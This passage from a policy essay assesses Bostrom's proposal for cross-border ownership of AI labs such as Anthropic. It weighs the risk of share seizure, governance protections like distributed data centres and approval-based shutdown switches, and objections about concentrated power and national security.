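A share is a legal claim, and the country where the company is based can refuse to honour it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A 2024 American law forced ByteDance to choose between giving up control of TikTok's American business and losing the American market. The law treats a 20% stake held by owners from a hostile country as control, and 20% is also the limit Bostrom suggests for one country's holding.

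Fear of losing the shares would reduce their effect even before anyone took them. If C's controller saw an even chance that the United States would freeze the 20% stake before it paid anything, the stake would count as only 10%. If money were its only motive, C would then cut its effort by 17% instead of 36%. The United States would also be most tempted to freeze the shares if an American lab won decisively, which is when they would be worth most.

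Anthropic is unlikely to pay dividends soon. It made a net loss of $104 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua, though much of that came from accounting charges. For years, an owner's return would probably come from a higher share price. The owner could collect that return only by selling its shares, which would also remove its reason to hold back in the AI race.

Bostrom suggests several protections:

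- public pledges, laws and treaties that commit governments not to nationalise the company or force foreigners out
- data centres and intellectual property in several countries, so that no single government can seize everything
- remote switches that stop the data centres unless enough participating countries keep sending approval

A president can easily break a predecessor's pledge. The other two protections are stronger, but a government worried about Chinese theft of American models is unlikely to spread those models around the world, let alone give other countries a way to switch off its data centres.

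The stakes might be safer if investors on each side owned shares in the other side's companies. Foreign investors' 60% of ByteDance, if they still own that much, is worth about $240 billion, so China already has a foreign-owned asset it could seize in retaliation. Chinese investors would need about 15% of Anthropic to have a similar amount at risk in the United States. Each government would then hesitate to seize the other side's shares, which would make the stakes more reliable in an ordinary trade dispute, but probably not in a war over Taiwan.

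### Would it concentrate power or weaken security?

Critics can fairly object that extending ownership would do little to slow anybody and would carry risks. A successful share swap would bring the leading labs closer to being a single company, with less reason to keep prices low or offer customers an alternative. Bostrom's proposal also has a version with only one company, in which the government could hold back its competitors or let it buy them. He does not say whether he prefers that version to one with several companies.

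Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control either. Bostrom cites research showing that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together have about a quarter of the votes at America's largest listed companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also delegate power to a few people. He also argues that open investment would spread gains and influence more evenly than nationalisation. He puts the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) at about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and at about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. But these figures measure share ownership, and they are weak evidence of who decides what a lab builds, since founders can keep most of the votes.

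The strength of the security objection depends on the size of the stake. A passive holder of 1% of Anthropic learns little that other shareholders don't, so the risk is small. A 20% stake held by the Chinese state would be riskier, even without votes, because money from it could help pay for Chinese labs and the threat to sell it all at once would give Beijing some influence over the company. American officials would have good reasons to refuse such a stake.

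Bostrom's best defence of open investment is to compare it with the realistic alternatives. If the United States nationalised its labs, China would have no stake in their success and even more reason to compete with them. This is a good argument against closing the labs to foreign investors altogether, even if foreign shareholdings never slowed a Chinese lab. But open investment is unlikely to slow the race. Governments would almost certainly block Chinese stakes large enough to change a Chinese lab's pace, and the stakes of 1% or 2% that they might tolerate would have almost no effect on it.
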